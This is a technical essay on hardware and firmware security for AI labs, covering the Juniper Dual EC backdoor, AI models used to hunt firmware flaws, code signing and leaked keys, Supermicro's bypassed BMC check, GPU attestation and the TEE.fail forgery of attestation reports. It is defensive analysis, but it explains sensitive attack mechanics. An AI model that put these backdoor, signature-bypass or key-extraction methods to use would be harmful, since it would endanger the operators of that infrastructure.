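On 17 December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies and the US government used these devices to protect their networks and to run VPNs, which are encrypted connections across the internet. Someone had made two separate changes. One added a fixed password that gave administrator access to anyone who knew it. The other let an attacker record VPN traffic and decrypt it.

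The second change affected how the device produced random numbers, which it needed to make encryption keys. ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, designed by NSA. It relies on two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret internal number s. In simplified form, each step works like this:

- The device outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ.
- It takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

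Suppose an attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ. She sees the output and tries the 65,536 possible values of the two missing bytes until she has the point sQ. She multiplies it by d and gets d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which gives her the device's next secret number. She can then predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate d from P and Q, so the scheme is safe as long as nobody chose Q in a way that reveals d.

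In 2012, someone replaced Q, a constant in Juniper's random number generator. The binary changed very little. Besides the new constant, it had a new expected answer for a self-test that would otherwise have failed. The generator's output looked as random as before to anyone who didn't know the secret number d, so no test of the output could have revealed the change.

ScreenOS was also supposed to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, X9.31, which should have made the choice of Q harmless. Checkoway and colleagues found that X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. The main routine was meant to run X9.31 in a loop until a counter passed 31, but another routine had already set the same counter to 32. Several experienced researchers read this code knowing that it probably contained a bug, but missed it before Willem Pinckaers spotted it. An accredited laboratory had also certified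 ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator without noticing that X9.31 never ran.

Juniper shipped the altered Q in August 2012 and reported it about three years and four months later. The password appeared in an April 2013 release and lasted about two years and eight months. SecurityWeek confirms that the password affected only a run of later releases, which suggests two separate intrusions or at least two separate decisions. The underlying weakness, Dual EC together with the faulty counter, arrived in ScreenOS 6.2 in October 2008, more than seven years before the announcement. These dates are approximate because Juniper's file dates, release notes and website disagree slightly.

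Outsiders also had a good reason to look sooner. In September 2013, the *New York Times* strongly implied that the NSA had designed Dual EC to be breakable. Juniper responded with a support article saying that ScreenOS used its own Q and passed the output through X9.31. By then both statements were false. Anyone who carefully decompiled the firmware could have discovered that X9.31 never ran, but nobody pointed this out publicly until after Juniper's announcement in 2015.

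After Juniper announced the problem, researchers examined the firmware and quickly found the password. They also compared patched releases with earlier ones and traced the VPN problem to the altered constants. These methods worked well once people knew there was something to find. Before that, an analyst comparing two ordinary releases would have seen one changed constant among many other changes, with nothing to mark it as important.

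Checkoway and colleagues then confirmed the attack by buying a NetScreen device, replacing Q in its firmware with a point of their own, and decrypting VPN connections from recorded traffic. The device accepted the altered firmware because it had no signing certificate installed. A lab could not run the same kind of experiment on a GPU that accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA.

After going through dozens of releases, the researchers could not say why Juniper had adopted Dual EC, how it had chosen its original Q, or whether anyone knew the matching d. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. The firmware does not contain the answers, which may be in Juniper's internal emails and change records.

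### AI models as analysts

Few people check firmware when nobody has raised an alarm, partly because skilled reverse engineers are scarce. AI models could change that. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic describe using the company's Mythos Preview model in two steps. They first had it reconstruct plausible source code from a closed binary without function names. They then gave it both the reconstruction and the original binary, and told it to look for vulnerabilities and check them against the binary.

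Anthropic reports that its model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and firmware flaws that let the company take full control of smartphones. Anthropic is describing its own product, and its claims were hard to check in April 2026. None of the vendors had fixed the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published hashes for some of the findings so that readers could later confirm that it had them at the time.

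Independent tests have had less impressive results. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave AI models Ghidra and asked them to find planted backdoors without source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49 percent of the time. Quesma, the company that ran the test, reports that the model also "frequently flagged safe software as dangerous". Progress is fast, though. The previous version, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 37 percent of the time, and another model now ranks ahead of Opus 4.6 in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*

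*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (August 2026) introduced a harder set of reverse-engineering tasks and found that AI agents still struggled with binaries, although they were good at finding flaws in source code.

Both sets of results may well be right, because they measure different things. Carlini and colleagues could run a model many times and keep whatever it found. In their work on open-source code, about a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The failed runs only cost money. The researchers also concentrated on memory errors, where a crash confirms that the flaw is real. A backdoor often has no such test. A hidden password works as its author intended, so the model has to determine whether the vendor intended it too.

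False alarms also create more work for a defender than for an attacker. Suppose a lab scans 200 clean firmware images and the tool wrongly flags one in ten. Its engineers then have to investigate 20 suspected backdoors by hand, without source code to check whether they are real. An attacker looking for a way in can discard the leads that fail.

Vendors can make their code harder for the models to analyze by obfuscating it, which means deliberately making it confusing to read. In early 2026, a customer told the security company Quarkslab that AI had made obfuscation pointless. Quarkslab tested AI agents on a series of increasingly protected binaries and concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either". Someone planting a backdoor can also use obfuscation.

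Carlini and colleagues expect these tools to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did, but accept that attackers could gain first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies. Restricting access gives some defenders a head start, and AI labs have the earliest access because they can use their own models before release. The restrictions help less against a state that can build or steal a comparable model.

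If a flaw in closed firmware is accidental, attackers will probably gain more than labs from finding it until vendors routinely run AI models on their own source code before each release. A lab that finds the flaw has to report it and wait for the vendor to fix it, whereas an attacker can use it the same day. Vendors should be able to find such flaws better than anyone else, since they have the source code and models work better with it.

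When a backdoor has been planted, better search tools shift the advantage to the defender, because the attacker already knows where it is. Even a tool that catches half of all backdoors would make planting one riskier for a state that has spent years on the operation. But a state can first test its backdoor against the public tools and revise it until none of them detects it. The backdoors in Quesma's test were probably much easier to find than one prepared this way.

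### Why a search cannot rule out a backdoor

After its review, Juniper said there was "no evidence of any other unauthorised code in ScreenOS", as quoted in ITPro's *Juniper Networks to ditch alleged NSA eavesdropping code*. The wording was suitably careful, since it did not claim that no such code existed. An analyst who finds a flaw can prove it by showing others how to reproduce it. To prove that there is no backdoor, she would have to establish how the firmware responds to every possible input and show that none of those responses helps an attacker.

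Testing cannot cover every input. Suppose a backdoor opens when the device receives one particular 16-byte value. There are 2^128 possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Reading the code might reveal the comparison, but firmware compares values constantly, for example when it checks passwords and signatures, and the backdoor could store only a hash of the secret value. An analyst would see an ordinary-looking check without knowing what passes it.

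Juniper's Q is an even harder case. An analyst could understand every instruction in ScreenOS and still not know whether the device was safe, because that depended on whether anyone knew the number d, which was not in the firmware. She also could not tell from the code whether the faulty counter was an accident or sabotage, because it would look the same either way.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many flaws analysts have missed in a binary by comparing independent searches. If two teams each find 20 flaws and 10 are the same, a simple estimate gives 40 flaws in total (20 × 20 ÷ 10). The teams have found 30 between them, so about 10 are left. But the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, so it is unreliable for backdoors, which are deliberately hidden.

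Any result also applies only to the release that the analyst examined. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA had changed the keys protecting memory erasure between driver versions. A lab that has studied one release need only study what changed in the next, but it has to understand those changes before installing the update, and within seven days if it follows RAND's advice on critical updates.

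## What does a vendor's signature prove?

A lab that cannot read or rebuild a vendor's code can at least check who approved it. Most of the closed firmware in an AI server is signed, and a well-designed device will not run an image without a valid signature.

### How a device checks a signature

Many firmware vendors use a method called RSA. The vendor picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret, and publishes their product N along with a second number e. From the primes it also calculates a private number d. Signing and checking then work like this:

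- The vendor computes the file's hash, h. It raises h to the power d, divides by N, and keeps the remainder, s. This is the signature, and the vendor ships it with the file.
- The device computes the hash of the file it received. It then raises s to the power e, divides by N, and accepts the file if the remainder equals the hash.

With the tiny primes 3 and 11, N is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 work. If h is 4, the signature is 16, because 4^7 leaves a remainder of 16. The device computes 16^3, gets a remainder of 4, and accepts the file. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the numbers no longer match. She would need d to make a new signature, and finding d means splitting N into its primes. Anyone can do that for 33, but nobody knows a practical way to do it for the numbers that vendors use, which can have more than 1,200 digits. (Real schemes also put the hash into a fixed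 format before signing it.)

The device also needs the right public key. If an attacker can replace it with her own, the device will accept her signatures. Careful manufacturers therefore store the key, or its hash, in permanent memory or in fuses, which are tiny links that nobody can restore once the factory has burned them.

Eclypsium's *The Keys to the Kingdom and the Intel Boot Process* reports that some BMC makers never check their firmware cryptographically. Others check an update when someone installs it but not when the BMC starts, or check at start-up using a key in rewritable memory. A lab should therefore ask a server maker when the BMC checks its firmware and where it keeps the key, since "our firmware is signed" could describe a very weak check.

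### How an H100 starts its GSP

The H100 performs several checks in a row. An NVIDIA engineer gave the order on a developer forum. On boards that have one, a separate security chip made by Microchip comes first, followed by the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. The Microchip part and the code fixed in the FSP both check the FSP's firmware. Gu and colleagues then trace the start of the GSP:

1. The driver unpacks two images, a small first-stage program and the main GSP firmware, and places them in ordinary host memory.
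2. It sends the FSP a message with the location of the first-stage program and that program's hash, public key and signature.
3. The FSP copies the first-stage program and checks its signature.
4. The first-stage program starts, copies the main firmware into GPU memory and checks it too.
5. The first-stage program then hands control of the GSP to the main firmware.

The copying matters because a hostile host can change its own memory at any time. If the FSP checked the image in host memory and fetched it afterwards, the host could replace the image between the two steps.

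The driver also supplies the public key, so a hostile driver could supply its own. To prevent this, the FSP presumably compares the key with a value fixed in the chip, but Gu and colleagues do not describe this comparison.

Anyone can confirm what the driver does, because NVIDIA publishes its source. The checks run in closed code inside the GPU, so outsiders have to infer them. Gu and colleagues write in their overview that the FSP checks both images, but in their detailed account they write that the first-stage program checks the main firmware. They also could not see how the GSP starts SEC2, because that step happens entirely inside the chip.

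Knowledge of one GPU generation doesn't fully apply to the next. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains that on the older Ampere GPUs, the FwSec code checks the other control processors' firmware after each reset. The developers worked this out from public drivers and documents, and warn that the details may change.

If the H100's checks work as they appear to, someone who controls the host can choose which NVIDIA-signed release the GPU loads but cannot alter that release.

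### Origin, integrity and content

If only the vendor can use its private key, a valid signature proves that the file came from the vendor and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The lab can therefore download firmware over a network, or buy it through a reseller, without trusting either.

A vendor's signature does not show that the code is safe. Vendors sign what their build systems produce, and nobody has to read it first. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) estimates that about 20 percent of firmware updates contain at least two or three flaws that were already public. Binarly sells tools that find such flaws, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would mean that vendors routinely sign code with known problems.

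The SolarWinds attackers got malicious code signed without stealing the signing key. They planted a program on the company's build system that replaced a source file with a malicious one while the product was compiling, and SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. Vendors often keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key, but such a device would have signed this update too.

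A signature also doesn't show that other customers received the same file. If a government compelled a vendor to make a special release for one lab, the signature on it would be as valid as any other.

### Stolen and leaked keys

Several hardware companies have lost control of private keys, and attackers did not need a state's resources to expose them. In 2022, the criminal group Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, claimed to have stolen 1 TB of data from NVIDIA and threatened to publish it unless the company removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its products. *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that the stolen data included two code-signing certificates, which criminals later used to sign malware.

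NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022) confirms that both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. Windows still accepted the older one in some cases because Microsoft had exempted drivers with certificates issued before 29 July 2015 so that old devices would keep working. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reported that all the malware seen up to then used the one that expired in 2014.

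These certificates are for signing Windows software. GPUs check their firmware with other keys, so nobody could have used the two certificates to sign a GSP image. Still, if a loosely organised group could steal them, NVIDIA's customers should not assume that its firmware keys are safe from a state.

A 2023 leak at MSI, which makes motherboards and gaming computers, exposed firmware keys. Binarly found keys for signing the firmware images of 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166. (Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*, an earlier report, puts the second figure at 116.) Boot Guard checks the first block of a computer's start-up firmware. Fuses in the chipset hold the hash of the manufacturer's root key. That key authenticates a second key, which authenticates the first block.

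Anyone with the leaked private keys could sign altered firmware that passed all these checks. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023) reports that researchers did this and installed the altered firmware on an MSI device. Malicious code installed this way could survive replacing the operating system and even the hard drive. Binarly also examined the firmware on MSI's website and concluded that nobody had planted malicious code there during the breach.

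Some keys turned up in products from several companies. Boot Guard keys from a 2022 leak matched devices from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel itself. Intel explained that some production systems used example keys from its reference code, which it shares with manufacturers to help them write firmware. In *Chips & Salsa Episode 59*, Intel says that, to its knowledge, none of its "production" signing keys has leaked. Binarly objects that Intel did not explain why its own servers used a sample key. Whether a key was meant for production or testing makes little difference to the owner of an affected server, because the server accepts anything signed with the matching private key.

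Test keys caused a larger problem in 2024. Secure Boot, a feature of a computer's start-up firmware, checks the operating system's loader. Whoever holds the private half of its top-level key, the Platform Key, can change the lists of software that the computer accepts or blocks. AMI had generated a test Platform Key, probably as part of its sample code, and many manufacturers never replaced it. Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* reported finding this key in hundreds of products.

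The private half of one such key was in a public code repository. Schneier (2024), in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*, relays that it was encrypted with a four-character password that anyone could have cracked. Hardly anyone noticed until Binarly's researchers found the key in January 2023.

After Binarly published its findings in July 2024, it let people upload firmware for checking. *PKfail* (2024), a conference presentation, reports untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 uploaded images, or about 8 percent. People chose to upload these images, perhaps because they suspected a problem, so the share among all computers could be quite different.

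Poor key handling probably explains many of these leaks. Binarly notes that most tools for generating Boot Guard keys are designed to read the private key from an ordinary file. It also found MSI's keys stored with the source code, so an attacker who copied the code would get the keys too.

These cases are also easier for defenders, because somebody found the keys in public. An intelligence service that steals a key has good reason to keep the theft secret and use the key rarely, and the lab would see only valid signatures.

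### Supermicro's faulty check

A signature check can fail even when the signing key is safe. NVIDIA's security researchers found such a flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) showed that the fix did not work.

A firmware image has several regions, such as the program that starts the BMC and the core of its operating system. To check an uploaded image, Supermicro's BMC computed one hash over all the regions that were supposed to be signed, but it read the list of those regions from the image itself. An attacker could keep the genuine content in an unused part of the file, change the list so that the BMC hashed that content, and put their own code where the BMC would run it. The hash would match and the signature would be genuine, but the BMC would run code it had not checked.

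On one motherboard, Ivanov's altered firmware also ran despite a root-of-trust feature that Supermicro advertised. At start-up, the BMC checked only the first programs it ran, and the altered part ran later.

Supermicro fixed these flaws, and Ivanov's team got around the fixes again. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) concludes that the January 2026 patches work. Repairing what began as one flaw had taken more than a year and three rounds of updates. Ivanov still has a reservation about one of the boards, because Supermicro put its new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already has full control of the BMC might bypass them.

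An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to exploit these Supermicro flaws, but a login flaw like the one in AMI's firmware could supply that access. CISA's assessment in the public record for one of the Supermicro flaws (Supermicro, 2025) lists no known exploitation. Somebody had to take the firmware apart to find the faulty check, because a lab could not have learned of it from Supermicro's signature, its release notes or a successful update.

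### Old releases and revoked keys

A signature stays mathematically valid forever, so the device needs another way to reject an old release with a known flaw. In a common form of rollback protection, the vendor gives each release a security version number, and the device stores the lowest number it will accept. If this minimum is stored in fuses, each burnt fuse raises it by one, and no software can lower it.

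Rollback protection is inconvenient for labs, which may want to return to the previous release if a new one crashes under their workload. Vendors therefore have reason to raise the minimum allowed version only after a serious flaw. Gu and colleagues ran two driver releases on the same host's H100s, which suggests that the H100 accepts a range of GSP releases, but they did not test whether it blocks flawed ones.

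Without such protection, attackers can install a flawed release themselves. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes criminals who disabled security software using an Intel driver with a flaw known since 2015. On one Supermicro board, Ivanov could downgrade the BMC from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. The 2026 patches block older releases on the boards he examined, but only because Supermicro moved parts of the firmware and the new check rejects the old layout. Supermicro still signs with the same keys, and Ivanov recommends changing them.

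When a signing key leaks, the vendor has to revoke it so that devices stop trusting it. On an ordinary computer, an administrator can block a certificate by changing a setting. But a GPU or BMC checks its first firmware before it has a network connection, so it can only use the data already in its memory and fuses to determine whether a key is still valid.

The vendor therefore has to update every device, and an attacker may reach some of them first. Revoking the key also makes older releases unusable, including any recovery copy that has only the old signature. If the factory burnt the leaked key's hash into the fuses, an update may not be able to replace the key at all. Alex Matrosov, Binarly's founder, told Duo that such a hash is "baked into the hardware root of trust". Binarly expects revocation to take years in some cases and to be impossible by design in others.

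Some designs limit the damage from a stolen key by using a root key to approve separate signing keys. According to Intel's *Security User Guide* for its D5005 accelerator card, the company can cancel a signing key to stop the card from returning to an older release. But nobody can revoke, change or erase the root key's hash once it is on the card. The vendor can make the root key much harder to steal by keeping it offline and using it only to approve signing keys. If someone steals it anyway, the card will still accept signing keys that the thief approves, and the owner can either keep using the card despite that risk or replace it.

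### Should the owner have a key too?

A device that accepts only firmware signed by the vendor also rejects its owner's repairs, even if the owner has the source code. Libreboot, a project that replaces closed start-up firmware with free software, notes that only the vendor can update the protected firmware when Boot Guard is on.

The problem gets worse when a vendor ends support. Intel had already done so for all the Intel products that Binarly named in its PKfail research, and Intel's *PKFail* (2024) states that they will receive no updates of any kind. Sarvepalli's warning for the US flaw-disclosure centre CERT/CC recommends firmware updates as a remedy, but owners of these products have none to install.

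Vendors still have good reasons for the restriction. A second key gives attackers a second target, and a lab may guard its key less well than NVIDIA does. Someone who intercepts a server in a warehouse could try to install their own key. Tenants would also lose protection, because confidential computing protects them from the cloud operator only if the operator cannot load its own GPU firmware.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to require signed firmware. If customers could install modified firmware, they might remove limits that the vendor uses to sell the same chip at different prices. Protecting those prices doesn't improve a lab's security, and a lab negotiating a large order needn't give this reason much weight.

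How much a second key, held by the lab, helps depends on whether the device accepts either signature or requires both. If either is enough, the lab can install its own repairs, but an attacker can install malicious code by stealing either key. If the device requires both, a thief with the vendor's key still needs the lab's signature. The lab can also refuse any release it has not examined, but it can't install a repair that the vendor hasn't signed.

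For GPU firmware, requiring both the vendor's and the lab's signatures looks like the better choice against a state attacker, because stolen vendor keys are a serious threat and the lab is unlikely to have the source code to write its own repairs. For a BMC with open firmware, the ability to install repairs matters more, provided the lab keeps its key offline and has several people approve each use.

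Both ideas have precedents. A computer's owner can usually replace its Platform Key, and anyone who had replaced AMI's test key would have been safe from that leak. But this key controls which operating system starts, not the firmware underneath. Intel's *Security User Guide* for its Arria 10 GX accelerator card strongly recommends that customers install a root key for the circuits they design themselves, while Intel keeps control of the card's BMC firmware. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, supports an owner's signature on the firmware itself.

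### Signatures against the six failures

The table assumes that the device checks every byte it runs, which Supermicro's BMCs did not.

| Failure | Does a signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the image after release | Yes |
| The release is outdated and flawed | Only if the device also has rollback protection and the vendor has raised the minimum version |
| An attacker steals the signing key | No, until the vendor revokes the key and the device learns of it |
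| An attacker compromises the build system | No; the vendor signs the malicious code itself |
| The vendor's source has a flaw or backdoor | No |
| The vendor stops supplying fixes | No; the check also blocks the owner's repairs |

A lab can sometimes detect the use of a stolen key by comparing hashes. Ivanov advises administrators to compare each download's hash with the one the vendor publishes. If an attacker has signed an image for one target, its hash will differ from the published one, unless the attacker has also altered the vendor's website. To guard against that, the lab can ask other customers for the hash of their copy. Comparing hashes would not have exposed the attack on SolarWinds, because the company sent the same corrupted file to everyone.

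## What does measuring firmware at boot prove?

Supermicro's BMCs ran altered firmware after a faulty signature check, and their owners had no record of what had run. Measured boot provides such a record without blocking any code, whereas secure boot uses the signature checks described so far to block code that lacks an approved signature. In measured boot, the machine takes a cryptographic hash of each piece of code before running it, and someone else later reads these measurements and decides whether to trust the machine.

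A bug in secure boot can let altered code run without leaving a trace. Measured boot also lets altered code run, but it records the code's hash. NVIDIA's recent GPUs use both methods.

### How the record works

Malicious code could rewrite a record in ordinary memory. Many machines therefore keep it in a special register that software can add to but not overwrite. Adding a measurement is called extending the register:

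new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means writing one value after the other. Only a restart returns the register to its starting value.

For a small example, let H write two numbers side by side, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The register starts at 00.

1. The root of trust measures the start-up firmware and gets 41. It extends the register, and 0041 leaves 41. Then it starts the firmware.
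2. The firmware measures the operating system's loader and gets 27. The register becomes 53, the remainder of 4127.
3. The loader measures the core of the operating system and gets 68. The register becomes 33, the remainder of 5368.

A verifier who knows the correct measurements can repeat the calculation and expect 33. If an attacker has altered the loader so that its measurement is 28, the register goes to 54 and ends at 36. The malicious loader is already running when the next stage is measured and can record any value for it, but it can't remove its own measurement. With this toy function, the attacker could bring the register back to 33 by recording a false 65, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a value for a real hash function.

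Each boot stage has to measure the next one before starting it, or the new code could supply its own measurement. Nothing measures the root of trust, so an attacker who controls it can record the hashes of clean firmware while running something else.

On a server's main board, the registers are usually in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that signs their values on request. Many other devices use DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which makes a key from a secret in the chip and the hash of the first replaceable firmware, so changing that firmware changes the key. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how its networking products report measurements through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard set of messages for requesting a device's certificates and signed measurements. On the BlueField-3 card,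 one certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable code, and the next contains a hash of the main firmware.

### Attesting an H100

A verifier can ask a GPU for a signed report of its measurements, which is device attestation. Gu and colleagues followed the process on an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's verifier software and kernel driver:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the GPU's fuses. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
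2. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to make a second key, the attestation key. The first key signs a certificate for the second.
3. The verifier, a program in the customer's virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates that leads up to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
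4. The verifier asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of these certificates.
5. The GPU sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. It also repeats a random number that the verifier chose, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
6. The verifier fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those two versions and checks the signature on them.
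7. It compares the measurements with the reference values. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work.

Separate records are more useful here than one combined value because the verifier can see which measurement is wrong. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result also shows whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging features are enabled.

The attestation report covers less than the label "driver" suggests. A developer who had compiled a modified kernel driver for another purpose was surprised that the GPU still passed after the verifier checked its "driver" measurements. A reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that these measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly".

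A malicious driver could expose the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU, so the lab has to check the driver another way. In a confidential virtual machine, the main processor can produce its own report about the machine's software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines an Intel processor's report with the GPU's. The customer needs both reports, and the processor's report covers the driver only if the customer has configured the virtual machine to measure the driver.

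### Three images that an attacker might use

If an attacker alters the GSP firmware and gets it past the signature check, its hash will differ from the one NVIDIA published for that version, so the comparison will fail. The altered firmware would also have difficulty misreporting its identity, because the attestation key's certificate includes a firmware identifier that has to agree with the report. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, though. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a development mode and unsupported versions as other causes, and advises customers to replace a system that still fails after they have ruled these out.

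An attacker might instead install an old NVIDIA release with a known flaw. The verifier looks up the reference values for whatever version the GPU reports, so the old release matches. NVIDIA can prevent this by revoking the certificate for those values, since the default settings in its *Evidence Policy* accept only certificates whose status is "good". Until NVIDIA does so, the lab itself has to reject the release.

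Customers can write their own rules for accepting a GPU. The example in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* is meant to check that each device is a GPU and that its measurements match. A rule can also check the driver and VBIOS versions, but the example doesn't. A lab that copied it unchanged would accept any outdated release that NVIDIA hadn't revoked.

In the worst case, the attacker has compromised NVIDIA's build system and added malicious code to an official release. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, the values are "generated as part of the Driver and VBIOS builds". The compromised build would therefore produce the malicious firmware and a matching hash. NVIDIA would sign both, so every GPU running the release would pass the check.

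This check shows that the GPU is running what NVIDIA published, but the lab has only NVIDIA's word that it is safe. Using another company's verifier doesn't help much. Intel offers one for its own processors, but it sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, which compares it with NVIDIA's values. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a verifier that does the comparison on the customer's machine but still gets its reference values and revocation answers from NVIDIA.

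An independent rebuild from source could break the circle, but NVIDIA's customers don't have the source code for GPU firmware.

### Keeping a list in the lab

A lab can still decide which of NVIDIA's releases to accept. Its security team would study a new release, install it on a few test machines, and record the measurements. Production servers would then have to match the lab's recorded measurements as well as NVIDIA's values before they received any model weights.

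This solves the problem of old releases, because the lab can remove a version from its list the day it learns of a flaw. It also stops a new release from spreading through the lab before anyone looks at it. If a release later turns out to be malicious, the stored reports show which servers ran it and when. But RAND's seven-day rule for critical updates leaves little time to study each one, so the lab will probably approve most of them after only a brief review.

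The list should cover more than version numbers. For example, a lab could require that debugging be off and that every GPU be one it bought. Each report contains a device identifier, which the lab can compare with its purchase records.

NVIDIA provides some of the tools for this. NVIDIA's *RIM Store* documents a function that reads reference values from local files instead of the company's service. For sites with no internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of reference values and revocation answers on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. A lab that relies on stored revocation answers has to refresh them often, or it may accept a release that NVIDIA has since revoked.

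Local copies of the reference values can also help a lab detect an attack aimed at it. NVIDIA's online service collects customers' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs. NVIDIA says it uses this data for security and troubleshooting, and promises to delete it when it is no longer needed. But an attacker inside NVIDIA could use such data to recognise one lab's requests and send only that lab false reference values that match malicious firmware made for it. The lab could detect this by comparing those values with a copy it had obtained earlier or through another customer.

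Labs can also compare their machines with one another, which doesn't require reference values from NVIDIA. Suppose a lab has 10,000 H100s that should all run the same driver and VBIOS. If the firmware measurements agree on 9,997 and differ on three, engineers should take those three out of service and find out why. This comparison works well against an attacker who tampered with a few servers in a warehouse, and it could also reveal a technician's mistake, but it can't detect a corrupted release that every machine received.

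Comparing whole servers is harder, because some TPM register values depend on each server's hardware and settings. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* includes only registers whose values stay the same across machines. For the other registers, a lab could compare each server with its earlier record and investigate changes that don't match a planned repair or update.

### After the machine has started

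A measurement identifies the code that a device loaded, but an attacker can take over that code later without changing the stored file. For example, if the GSP's firmware mishandles one of the driver's commands, an attacker on the host might send a malformed command and run their own code on the GSP. The firmware's recorded hash and the next attestation report would both still be correct.

The login flaw in AMI's BMC firmware is a real example of the same problem. The firmware was genuine, so its hash would have matched AMI's reference value.

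NVIDIA lists "Runtime / Dynamic States" among the things its GPUs measure, without explaining what they are. They may be settings that the GPU reads when it makes the report. If so, the report could expose an attacker who had switched off a protection, but probably not one who had changed a few instructions in the GSP's working memory.

Attackers can also use inputs that nobody measures. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites an attack on confidential virtual machines through ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs. The boot measurement left these tables out, so a malicious host could use them to insert code into the core of the customer's operating system without changing the measurement.

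Frequent restarts help because they erase malicious code that exists only in working memory. The attacker then has to break in again or alter the stored firmware, and the next measurement would record an altered image.

### Forged reports

Attestation fails completely if an attacker obtains the key that signs the reports. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues made public a cheap way to do this on current servers (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They used tweezers and a simple soldering iron to build an interposer, a device that connects to the wiring between a processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, including an outdated second-hand logic analyser to record the signals, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000.

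In confidential mode, Intel and AMD server processors encrypt what they write to memory, so the interposer captures only encrypted data. But the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address always gives the same result. An observer can therefore tell when a value recurs at an address without decrypting it.

The researchers used this to steal an attestation key from an Intel processor. Intel's signatures consist of two public numbers, r and s, where

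s = (h + r × d) / k

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, and k is a secret number used only once (the arithmetic is modulo a large public number). To make a signature, the processor looks up entries in a table using successive pieces of k. Chuang and colleagues recognised the encrypted entries as the processor read them, which gave them k from a single signing operation. Anyone who knows k can rearrange the formula to get d = (s × k − h) / r.

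With the stolen key, they could sign false reports for any software on any machine. The processor they took it from was fully up to date, and Intel's system rated it as trusted. They also ran GPU programs without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They did this without stealing NVIDIA's key, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer along with a forged Intel report that made the rest of the machine look trustworthy.

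TEE.fail came weeks after two similar attacks (The Hacker News, 2025). The earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5 (Intel, 2025). Intel considers all such physical attacks outside the scope of its protections. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no plans for a fix. Intel told the researchers that it can't correct the encryption in existing processors with a microcode update.

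The attack is not easy to carry out in a guarded data centre, because someone has to open a server and attach the interposer, and the attacker must control the operating system to steer the right data past it. But the attacker doesn't need to open one of the lab's own servers. A key from any trusted processor, perhaps one bought for the purpose, can sign reports that appear to come from a genuine machine, and a state could easily afford that. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept reports only from processors they know to be in secure places. A lab that owns its servers can do this fairly easily, but a tenant would have to rely on the operator's list of processors.

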